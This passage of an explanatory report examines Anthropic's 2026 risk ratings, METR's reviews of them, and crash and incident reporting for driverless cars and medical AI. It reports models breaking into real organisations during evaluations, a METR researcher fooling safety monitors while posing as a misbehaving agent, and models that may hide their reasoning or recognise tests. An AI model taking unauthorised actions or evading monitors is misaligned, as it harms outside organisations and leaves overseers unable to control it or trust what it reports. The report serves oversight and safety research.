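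Both companies have since proposed triggers that wouldn't depend on one developer. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that Amodei wants a law letting regulators block a release, or even internal training, if they judge the risk unacceptable. InfoCom, a Greek technology outlet, reports that OpenAI's leaders want shared capability thresholds, with companies proving that their safeguards are adequate before a model crosses one. They propose to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that laboratories' perplexity figures are hard to compare and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code, so for now the company itself would judge whether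 it had crossed a threshold.

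## What did the periodic risk reports of 2026 find, and what did they revise?

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned behaviour by its models could contribute to a catastrophe from "very low" to "low". It also concluded that another rating, from February, had been too favourable. These ratings are provisional estimates, like the dosing error rate that Harbour's company revised in December, but Anthropic expresses them in words, so readers can't tell whether "low" means twice the risk of "very low" or a hundred times.

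The series began in October 2025, when Bowman, Wagner and colleagues published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) as practice for reports the company might have to write later. It covered only sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and the similar Opus 4.1. In February 2026 Anthropic published a *Sabotage Risk Report* on the newer Claude Opus 4.6 and its first full *Risk Report* (2026), which added three other threats. For each threat, Anthropic considers both the risk its models add to what other companies' models already pose and the risk the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices.

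| Threat | What could happen | February, as first published | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, later called misalignment in high-stakes settings | A model working inside a powerful organisation tampers with its systems or decisions and makes a later catastrophe more likely | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research | AI speeds up research so much that it upsets the balance of power or makes AI itself dangerous sooner | Very low | Low, with less confidence |
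| Known chemical and biological weapons | People with few resources get help in obtaining one | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| New chemical and biological weapons | Better-resourced groups create one that could do far more damage than COVID-19 | Low, with substantial uncertainty | No increase reported |

The August column is based on rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog analysis that reports that the ratings for misalignment and known weapons rose. It reports that the rating for automated research stayed at "low", but the February table lists it as "very low". Anthropic was revising that part of the February report in the spring, so it may have changed the rating between the two editions.

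### Why the rating stayed at "very low"

Anthropic's case in the pilot rested on Opus 4's limited abilities, its apparent lack of consistent dangerous goals, its similarity to earlier models, and the company's monitoring and security. The model often made clear errors on tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work. It was also poor at hiding what it was doing. In one test, it had to complete a harmless task and a secret harmful one without alerting an automated monitor. When it could reason at length before acting, it could not avoid mentioning the secret task. Anthropic cautioned that better prompting might have improved these results, and that the risk could increase substantially if any one of the four supports weakened substantially.

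Two of the supports weakened within months. By February, Opus 4.6 could do many tasks that take a human specialist hours, though not with full reliability. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) described Claude Mythos Preview, then available only to selected customers, as capable of many tasks that take hours or days. Anthropic also gave less weight to the comparison with earlier models, because the jump in ability from Opus 4.6 was larger than the jumps between previous releases. It rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

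The April rating combined two estimates: how likely the model was to attempt something dangerous, and how likely an attempt was to succeed despite the company's safeguards. If the first were 1% and the second 10%, for example, the risk would be 0.1%. Strong safeguards can therefore make up for doubts about a model. But if an attempt is five times as likely to succeed as the company estimates, the risk is also five times as high.

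Anthropic acknowledged in April that it had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It didn't think these errors created significant risks with Mythos Preview, but said the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. Three days after publication, it corrected its account of how it had tested the system that monitors training. Testers had attacked only one key component of that system. This made the evidence that the monitoring worked slightly weaker than first reported, but the rating stayed the same.

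| Document | Main models | Evidence up to | Misalignment rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October 2025 | Opus 4 | 20 August 2025 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| Risk Report, February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | No coverage date yet | Very low but not negligible |
| Alignment Risk Update, April 2026 | Mythos Preview | No coverage date yet | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| System card, 24 July 2026 | Opus 5 | 24 July at the latest | Very low |
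| Risk Report, 14 August 2026 | Mythos 5 and Model 2 | 15 July 2026 | Low |

The ratings are not strictly comparable because Anthropic changed what they cover. In February the threat included a model that made honest mistakes in high-stakes situations, but the April and August editions excluded such mistakes. The rating rose from "very low" to "low" while the category narrowed, so the increase may have been larger if the definition had stayed the same.

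### The move to "low"

Anthropic attributed the August increase to recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. According to The Next Web, it also wrote that its arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low", but that it had raised the rating to allow for uncertainty.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument on misalignment on eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, so they probably could not do much harm without leaving signs. Others are that severe misalignment affecting most of a model's behaviour would probably have come to light, and that the company's safeguards would probably limit the damage from problems it has missed. Anthropic also listed limitations, and Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that models may recognise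 tests more often than researchers believe and may understand the company's monitoring better than it assumes. Either problem would weaken several of the claims.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz examines the claims one by one in *Anthropic Risk Report: August 2026*. He agrees that "low" is the right rating but finds much of the reasoning weak. He points out that the total risk could hardly be lower, since one of the eight claims already puts the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, such as through poisoned training data, at "low".

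His strongest objection is to Anthropic's argument that it would probably notice if its models were behaving dangerously. In 141,006 evaluation runs, the models had internet access that the company had not intended, and it did not notice until events at OpenAI prompted it to search its records. Three of those runs included break-ins at real organisations. The incidents showed that Anthropic could miss serious misbehaviour for months, so they were evidence about one of the assumptions behind the "very low" rating, although The Next Web described the higher rating as a response to uncertainty, not to new evidence.

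### What happened after 15 July

Hugging Face disclosed its break-in on 16 July, the day after the August report's coverage date. Anthropic's first three incidents became public on 30 July, and on 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. Anthropic changed the rating because of later disclosures. If it had stopped at 15 July, it would probably have published "very low" again.

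This helps to explain why the August report rated the risk higher than the system card for Claude Opus 5, which rated it "very low". Anthropic released Opus 5 with that card on 24 July, six days before it disclosed the three incidents. The August report doesn't cover the model, which came out nine days after the coverage date. Anthropic gave the higher rating mainly because the incidents had created uncertainty, much of it about the company's own testing and monitoring. That part of the uncertainty applies to Opus 5 too, so the card's lower rating doesn't show that the newer model is safer.

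A fourth incident emerged too late for the July disclosure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, explains that the first search had missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Staff found these in August while preparing files for METR, and one recorded a break-in from January 2026 by an early version of Opus 4.6.

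The January break-in happened before the February report, which rated the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 as very low but not negligible. Nobody at Anthropic knew about the break-in then. The company later restated its February rating for biological weapons, and the break-in is a good reason to re-examine the sabotage rating too.

The case for raising that rating is not overwhelming. In all four incidents, according to the evaluation instructions, Claude was in a simulation without internet access. A model that breaks into a real company because it believes the company is simulated may have made an honest mistake, and Anthropic no longer counts those as misalignment. The incidents are therefore stronger evidence about Anthropic's test environments than about the models' goals. They would count more heavily under February's wider definition of misalignment, which included honest mistakes.

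Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. A first filter looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This search provides much better evidence than the original one, mainly because staff didn't have to guess beforehand which evaluations might have had internet access. The filter and Claude could still have missed real break-ins, and finding four known cases is a small test of how often they do.

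The August report, the posts of 30 July and 31 August, and the September assessment each contain part of the account. The next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027 under Anthropic's six-month limit and could bring these parts together.

### The missing filters and February's rating

In February, Anthropic rated the risk that its models would help someone obtain a known chemical or biological weapon as "very low but not negligible". One reason was its classifiers, the software that blocks dangerous exchanges as they happen. Some users were exempt from them, and the company said it vetted these users manually.

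The classifiers weren't running on the platforms where contractors rate and test Claude's replies. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging of what the classifiers would have blocked. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people hired and checked by outside vendors used these platforms, producing around 133 million exchanges. According to the August report, many of the vendors' checks could not have stopped even an unsophisticated attacker.

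Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*, a French account, notes that Anthropic discovered the problem after publishing the February edition, which had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic has now restated the February rating as "low", though Clubic gives the new wording as "low but not negligible".

This revision, unlike Harbour's in December, was necessary because the assessment had left out a large body of use. Adjusting for reporting delays could not have corrected the omission, because nobody knew that the exchanges were unprotected.

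To find out whether anyone had exploited the gap, Anthropic ran another model, Claude Sonnet 5, over every message people sent in the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from contractors doing red-teaming, or trying to provoke harmful replies to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. They found a handful of conversations that could have had both legitimate and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

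The red-teaming transcripts are the weak point. Anthropic wrote that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and a red-teaming role would have given them a good excuse to ask about weapons. If the 30 transcripts came from the 378, then by the rule of three there could still be about 35 concerning ones among the other 348, even though the 30 contained none. A small team could have read the rest in a few days. The result also depends on how many dangerous conversations Sonnet 5 failed to flag.

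Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. That may be right, but the company also said the discovery suggested an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". A second failure on the same platforms supports this. In April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had obtained a key that let them use models beyond their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview without its blocking classifiers for biology.

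### Automated research and moving thresholds

Anthropic also became less confident in its rating for automated research than in earlier reports. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* quotes the company as attributing this to the saturation of its clearest tests, meaning that its best models score so highly that the tests no longer measure improvement.

Other measures gave conflicting results for Model 2, an internal model that Anthropic doesn't plan to release. On the company's general capability index, it scored about 1.5 points above Mythos 5, a gap that Mowshowitz equates to roughly a month of progress. On a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic estimated that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as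 fast.

Since February, Anthropic has changed two of the thresholds it uses to decide when a model has become more dangerous. The threshold for new chemical and biological weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" the people making them, but now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In August the company said that its models might give relevant attackers significant uplift but didn't meet the new threshold. On a plain reading, a model that gives significant uplift might have met the old threshold.

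Mowshowitz thinks it is reasonable to treat a substitute for scarce experts as the main scenario, but he worries about ignoring other routes to a weapon. He expects Anthropic to loosen a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat a plainly dangerous model as having crossed a threshold even if it hasn't. That may often lead to sensible decisions, but it means outsiders can't use the statement "our models have not crossed the threshold" to track risk from one report to the next unless the company applies the old and new wording to the same models.

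### Who checked the reports

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since the pilot, for which the company gave it drafts with and without redactions (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). In 2026 METR began reviewing reports in two stages. It first assessed the Opus 4.6 sabotage report that Anthropic published on 11 February, then a revised draft from 3 March. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the March draft, found that the evidence was clearly presented on the whole but that more analysis would have helped in places. METR published both reviews on 12 March, with an appendix on how they differed.

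METR also reviewed the February Risk Report's section on automated research twice, covering first the text as of 27 April and then the changes it expected Anthropic to make. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) contains two important criticisms. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey, although METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also thought the argument overlooked the danger of AI greatly speeding up research before it could do all of the work. Anthropic's August discussion of how much faster its research had become is directly relevant to this second criticism.

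This process is slow. METR published the reviews on 8 May, more than two months after the February report. They apply only to Opus 4.6 and less capable models, though Mythos Preview was already a month old by then.

The August report also received two METR reviews, under very different terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they call relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but did neither. Its comments led to small changes in wording and method but did not change the conclusions. The review came out on 20 October, 67 days after the report.

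The second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), came on 5 November, 83 days after the report. METR had much better access for this review, which drew on a private version of the report and extensive internal data. Anthropic could remove only non-public information, and METR could tell readers whether anything had been removed and whether it mattered to the findings. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by then.

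That disagreement is valuable because it shows that METR was willing to contradict the company that had given it access. It also shows that the threshold is imprecise, since two groups with much of the same evidence disagreed on whether the models had passed it. Mowshowitz's heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summarises METR's position as questioning the report's methods while affirming that the risk is low.

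As of the August edition, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an external review. Mowshowitz thinks it should request one next time. METR's reviews partly fill the gap, but METR conducted them under terms Anthropic had agreed to. If the Trust requested a review, management would not be choosing when to invite scrutiny.

Anthropic also tried an unusual internal check. It gave an instance of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft section on misalignment misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. The model took 24 minutes. Its review described the section as largely faithful, but included criticisms that Anthropic published and called fair:

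- One passage was more reassuring than the evidence supported. It relied on a system for keeping certain alignment research out of the training data, and this system had failed repeatedly.
- Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that the model ranked among the most informative about alignment, when it could have published a less detailed version.

The review also revealed that senior staff had disagreed about whether to raise the misalignment rating. This kind of check could find omissions because a model can search far more internal material in half an hour than an outside reviewer could read in weeks. But the favourable parts of the review offer little reassurance, because if Mythos 5 were misaligned in the way the report considers, it would have a reason to approve the section.

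### METR's report on four companies

METR's own Frontier Risk Report covered four companies over the same period, from 16 February to 16 March 2026. The shared period makes comparison easier, since Anthropic's own reports follow dates that no other company uses. An outside author can also ask each company the same questions.

METR's June 2026 progress report describes a test of Anthropic's monitoring in which a METR researcher spent weeks inside the company with access to its systems, acting as a misbehaving AI agent might. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also been able to read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Because companies can read much of a model's written reasoning, METR concluded that defeating the monitors would be very hard for current models.

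This conclusion depends on models continuing to reveal their plans in writing. According to Mowshowitz, the August report disclosed that Anthropic had exposed its models' reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot". OpenAI's own research found that such pressure can lead models to hide their reasoning. Mowshowitz also lists a case in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources.

METR planned to repeat the exercise in 2026, but a second edition does not seem to have appeared by November. METR's autumn reviews covered OpenAI and Anthropic separately, so they can't show whether the four companies have become safer or more dangerous relative to one another.

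### Can anyone check a verbal rating?

Harbour's company estimated 65 incidents and later counted 58, so readers could judge how accurate the estimate was. Readers can't check an estimate of "very low" this way. In the pilot, Anthropic explained that it didn't understand the possible routes to catastrophe well enough for its staff to agree on a numerical probability. That is a candid reason to avoid a number, since a precise one would suggest knowledge the company didn't have.

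Even a numerical risk estimate would be nearly impossible to check against events. If "very low" meant a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe in each six-month period and "low" meant 1 in 100, the chance of two years without a catastrophe would be 99.6% under the first rating and 96.1% under the second. Two such years would barely favour one rating over the other, and it would take about 165 years without a catastrophe for the evidence to favour "very low" by 20 to 1.

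The misalignment rating is also hard to check, because Anthropic is mainly concerned with actions that make a later catastrophe more likely, for example by half or more. If a model hid a flaw in some code and raised the chance of a future disaster from 2% to 3%, there might be no visible harm for years. A lack of visible harm is therefore weak evidence that the rating was right.

The assumptions behind a rating are much easier to check. In February, Anthropic relied on biological classifiers that weren't running on the contractor platforms. It also wrongly believed that certain evaluations had no internet access. Anyone can count such failures, see how long each lasted and ask whether the company changed the rating afterwards. The reports have been useful by this standard, because Anthropic states many of its assumptions in them and has admitted that some failed.

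Mowshowitz raises a problem that this approach can't solve. The August report considers eight routes by which a misaligned model might cause a catastrophe and explains why each is unlikely. He argues that this provides little assurance about unlisted dangers, because Anthropic designed its safeguards with those eight in mind. He points to OpenAI's troubles in the summer, when most of the damage was a side effect of agents pursuing their tasks rather than the deliberate harm that Anthropic's list emphasises.

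He is nevertheless one of the reports' stronger defenders. He had doubted their value but changed his mind after reading the August edition, because Anthropic disclosed much alarming information it had no obligation to publish. The Next Web notes that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. If readers treated every admission as a sign that Anthropic was the most dangerous company, they would reward companies that disclose less.

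Another defence is that Anthropic's record makes its judgement worth trusting. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the arrangement depends on trust because the company can rewrite its policy at any time. In a reply to critics that Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei lists decisions that cost the company money, including strict biological filters that frustrate legitimate biologists and holding back its Mythos-class models from general release between February and June 2026. These decisions are good evidence that Anthropic takes the risks seriously, but poor evidence that its ratings are accurate. The filters were missing from 133 million exchanges in the area where Amodei says he wants "zero tolerance".

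Anthropic could make the ratings easier to test by saying in advance what would change them. The April update includes a section on observations that could alter its assessment, and Anthropic could open each Risk Report by checking the previous edition's list of these observations. For example, it might say it would raise a rating if it found any group of users without filters, or if its monitors missed more than a certain share of planted attacks. It could also give a rough range for each term, such as between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year for "very low". Nobody could confirm the range from outcomes, but readers would know how large a change Anthropic meant when it moved from "very low" to "low".

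## What do driverless cars and medical AI show about counting outcomes?

Anyone can check a crash rate against events, which isn't possible with a rating of "very low". A driverless taxi company knows how far its cars have driven, collisions are usually obvious, and human drivers on the same streets provide a comparison. Medical AI should be nearly as easy to measure, because hospitals keep records and doctors often eventually learn what was wrong with a patient. But there is much less public data on medical AI than on driverless cars.

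### What US companies must report about crashes

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, has required certain companies to report crashes since 2021. Its current rules, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. They cover automated driving systems, which do all the driving, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and brakes while a human watches the road. A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact.

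| What happened | Deadline |
|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Five calendar days after the company hears of it |
| A vehicle towed away (automated systems only) | Five calendar days after the company hears of it |
| Lesser property damage (automated systems only), usually above $1,000 | The 15th of the next month |
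| Important new information about a crash in a five-day report | The 15th of the next month |

The deadline starts when the company receives any allegation of a crash, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it hasn't checked the facts. A company that fails to report a crash, or reports it untruthfully, faces a penalty of up to $27,874 a day.

The only items companies can ask NHTSA to keep confidential are the software version, whether the car was in conditions it was designed for, and the written description of the crash, which is often the most useful part of the report.

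In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), NHTSA kept its crash-reporting order unchanged and said it planned to turn it into a regulation. It expects about 5,425 reportable crashes a year involving automated systems. It expects companies to update about 4% of their five-day reports on these systems, compared with 9% for Level 2, because driverless cars carry more sensors and record more. Reports that are never updated may still be incomplete. *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the NHTSA web page that accompanies the data, explains that a company must pass on new information it receives but doesn't have to look for more.

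NHTSA's order doesn't require companies to report how far their vehicles have driven. Some commenters wanted it to, but NHTSA replied that the order is an "early-warning mechanism" for finding defects and isn't designed for comparing companies. The agency can request mileage when it investigates. Leaving mileage out is reasonable for a regulator looking for faults, but readers can't calculate a crash rate from the public data. A company with good sensors may also report more crashes than a rival because it detects more of them.

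### How Waymo builds a human benchmark

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, voluntarily publishes the missing mileage. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo combines that figure with its crash reports to NHTSA and compares the result with a human benchmark, an estimate of how many crashes average drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

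The benchmark starts with police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo counts only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where it has driven relatively little. It makes three further choices that affect the result.

A crash rate depends on whether it counts crashes or crashed vehicles. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but one crashed vehicle for every 100 miles driven. A driverless taxi company's figures follow the second method, because it counts each of its own cars that crashes. In 2022 the US had about 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, so a company that compared its cars with the first figure would make them look considerably worse than they are.

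Comparisons between driverless cars and human drivers can easily go wrong. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compared a rate of 1.67 driverless-car incidents per million miles with a human rate of about 2.1 police-reported crashes. The paper warned that its incidents came from several places and included near misses, while its mileage came only from California. Another mismatch is that the human figure appears to count crashes rather than crashed vehicles.

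The comparison also depends on how unreported crashes are counted. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, whereas Waymo must report every one it knows of. Waymo therefore raises the human rate for injuries of any severity. If it divides by 0.68, the unadjusted human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 74%, so it would still have fewer injury crashes. Waymo makes no such adjustment for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes those comparisons slightly unfavourable to Waymo.

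The last choice is how to account for where the cars drive. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles in a city centre and two in the suburbs, and drive 80% of their miles in the suburbs. Their average is 2.8. If a taxi fleet drives 70% of its miles in the centre, human drivers with the same split of miles would have a rate of 4.8. Waymo weights its human benchmark by location in this way. The benchmark for injuries of any severity is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a single national average would be a poor comparison for either city.

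Waymo's comparison with human drivers still can't adjust for the time of day. Human crash rates are higher late at night, but the mileage data are annual averages. Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if someone alleges that the car contributed. This matches police records, which don't list untouched vehicles, but it would exclude a collision between two other cars that were swerving to avoid a Waymo.

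The average driver may also be a low bar, since the average includes drunk drivers, distracted drivers and people in old cars. Waymo cites an insurance study that Swiss Re did with it over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of newer cars, so the age of the cars seems to explain little of the difference. The study doesn't separate out sober drivers, and Waymo says nobody has good local data on how many miles sober drivers drive.

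### Waymo's results, and how certain they are

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Waymo's crashes and the number expected | Reduction, with 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 and 1,024 | 82% (79% to 85%) |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 and 437 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 and 58 | 95% (85% to 99%) |

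(The counts follow from the percentages that Waymo publishes. The ranges are a standard calculation for counts of rare events and treat the human rate as exactly known.)

The serious-injury result looks the best, but it rests on only three crashes, so its range is more than twice as wide as the one for injuries of any severity. Waymo reported a 92% reduction in serious injuries after about 170 million miles and 94% after about 221 million, in the edition to March 2026. The reduction for airbags stayed at 82% or 83% throughout.

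The March and June figures both imply three serious crashes, although the expected number rose from about 50 to 58. Waymo may still have to revise the June count, because it classifies a crash as serious only after obtaining the police report and marks it as "unknown" if the report hasn't arrived by publication. Harbour's complaints have the same reporting delay, which for Waymo affects the most serious crashes.

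The methods come from peer-reviewed work by Waymo's researchers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a 2026 comparison of driverless and human crashes, summarises these studies. A 2024 study covering 7.1 million miles found 80% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) extended this to 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash, and found the largest reduction at intersections. The regularly updated website now applies the same approach to almost five times the distance. Outsiders can repeat the calculations because the crash reports and human data are public, but they have to rely on Waymo for the mileage.

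A crash type's share of the total can also be misleading. In the June data, Waymo had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, where human drivers would have had 169. These crashes still make up 48% of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with 17% of those expected from human drivers, because Waymo's intersection crashes were much further below the expected number, at 15 instead of 404. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares only the mix of crashes that occurred. This is useful where companies don't publish mileage, but it can't show whether a company has fewer crashes.

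### Why death rates take so long to settle

*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US death rate at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. At a round rate of 1 per 100 million miles, average drivers would have been involved in about 2.7 deaths over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. This estimate is rough because the national rate includes freeways and country roads. Even if Waymo's cars had been in no fatal crashes, a fleet only as safe as average drivers would have about a 7% chance of matching that record.

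By the rule of three, a clean record becomes reasonable evidence of an improvement once about three events would have been expected. Waymo drove about 51 million miles between the March and June editions, or 3.9 million a week. At that pace, the time needed varies enormously with the outcome:

| Outcome | Miles in which average drivers would have three | Time at Waymo's pace |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.8 million | A day and a half |
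| Airbag deployment | 1.9 million | Three days |
| Serious injury or death | 14 million | Just under four weeks |
| Death | 300 million | About a year and a half |

These times are minimums because they assume no deaths. One death would raise the distance needed to about 470 million miles. If Waymo's true death rate were 80% below average, it would need roughly 630 million miles for a good chance of showing a difference at the usual 5% level. If the true rate were half the average, it would need about 1.9 billion miles, which would take another eight years at the current pace.

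Waymo accepts that it hasn't driven far enough to compare deaths separately, so it includes them in "serious injury or worse". This is better than reporting serious injuries alone, which would make a system look safer if it killed people outright instead of injuring them. But a reduction in serious crashes doesn't prove an equal reduction in deaths. Deaths could fall much less than injuries if driverless cars avoided nearly all ordinary crashes but occasionally failed badly.

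The same problem affects individual cities. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) reported that, in the data to March 2026, Waymo had no serious crashes in Atlanta, where average drivers would have had about 1.2. An average driver would have a 30% chance of that result. By June the website showed a 100% reduction in Atlanta, Austin and Los Angeles. The expected numbers of crashes were about 1.9, 3.6 and 10, so the chance of having no serious crashes by luck was about 15% in Atlanta, 3% in Austin and well below 0.1% in Los Angeles. Only the Los Angeles result is strong evidence. Waymo has been fairly careful with limited data in other cases. For example, Waymo (2025) left Atlanta and Mountain View out of its comparisons because it had driven too few miles there.

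Waymo's main figures also combine every version of its software since the service began. Waymo argues that splitting the miles would leave too few in each group, which is true for serious injuries but much less true for minor ones. If a faulty update had doubled the rate of injury crashes from April to June 2026, the cumulative reduction would have fallen only from 82% to 79%, and few readers would have noticed. The quarter's own figure would have shown the problem clearly, so Waymo could publish both quarterly and cumulative figures, as drug companies do in their periodic reports. Readers can already work out an approximate quarterly figure by subtracting one edition's totals from the next's.

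### Cruise's incomplete report

A crash count can be correct even if the report of the crash leaves out the most important fact. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

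Cruise's first written report to NHTSA, filed the next day, described the collision but not the dragging. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate later found that more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October. In some meetings staff played a video of the crash and expected regulators to notice the dragging themselves, but connection problems made the video hard to watch.

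California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because state officials believed the company had misrepresented the crash. Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars the following month. In 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million, and separately paid a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting it had submitted a false report. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service that December.

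Another driver was largely at fault for the first part of the crash, but Cruise's software made the car pull over. A table of crash rates would show one serious injury whether or not Cruise had mentioned the dragging. Regulators needed a description of the dragging to see that other Cruise cars might do the same thing.

Interim reports can legitimately leave things out, usually because the facts aren't in yet. Cruise couldn't give that reason because it knew what had happened after the impact. If it hadn't known, it could have said so and updated the report. NHTSA has since dropped its one-day deadline, so under the current order it would receive the first report of such a crash five days after the company heard about it. Information that arrived later in October could wait until 15 November. This gives companies time to write a fuller first report, but it gives NHTSA less time to stop other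 cars from repeating the mistake.

### Disputes over Tesla's figures

CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* reported in February 2026 that Tesla's driverless taxis had been in 14 crashes since their launch the previous June. That count could reflect a good or poor record, depending on how far the taxis drove, but the public had neither the mileage nor descriptions of the crashes. Tesla had asked NHTSA to withhold parts of its reports as confidential.

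Newly unredacted reports showed in May that remote operators had been driving during at least two of the crashes, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxi*. One operator drove a car over a kerb and into a metal fence, and another hit a construction barricade at about 9 miles an hour. These crashes are better evidence about remote driving than about the software, but the crash count doesn't show who was driving.

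The argument over Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), is harder to settle. Tesla claims roughly nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. Motorhead (2026), a pseudonymous critic of the company, replies in the blog post *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* that crashes have grown faster than miles driven. The post counts 414 non-highway airbag crashes between January and September, 186% more than a year earlier.

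An increase of 186% means 2.86 times as many crashes, so the crash rate would be unchanged if city miles had also grown 2.86 times. NHTSA doesn't collect data on those miles, so the critic has to rely on Tesla's own reports, which undercount crashes, according to the post. Neither side is measuring the software alone, because a person supervises the system and prevents some of its crashes. The fairest comparison would therefore be with attentive drivers in similarly new cars.

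### Medical AI: reports without a denominator

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software that reads scans or warns of a dangerous heart rhythm. A manufacturer must generally report a death, a serious injury or a dangerous malfunction within 30 days of learning about it. These reports go into a public database called MAUDE, and doctors and patients can also submit reports. The FDA warns that nobody can use the database alone to calculate how often a device causes harm, because many events go unreported and the database doesn't record how often people use each device.

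Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined the reports on roughly 950 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 2010 and 2023. They found fewer than a thousand reports, most of them about a few products, and concluded that the reporting system was insufficient for judging whether such devices are safe and effective. Most devices had no reports, which could mean that a device is very safe, that nobody uses it, or that nobody recognises its mistakes.

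Mistakes by medical AI are easier to overlook than car crashes, which can set off an airbag immediately. Suppose software helps radiologists read 500,000 chest scans a year, and doctors miss 100 cancers that they would have found without it. The patients learn of their cancers months later, and each case looks like an ordinary human mistake because a radiologist signed the report, so no one has a reason to report the software.

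The reports that do exist often concern problems outside the algorithm. *More than algorithms* (Lyell and colleagues, 2023) analysed 266 reports on devices that use machine learning and found that most involved the data going into the device, such as a poor-quality image. Problems with how people used the devices were less common but about four times as likely to cause harm. A company that tested only its algorithm would miss both kinds of problem.

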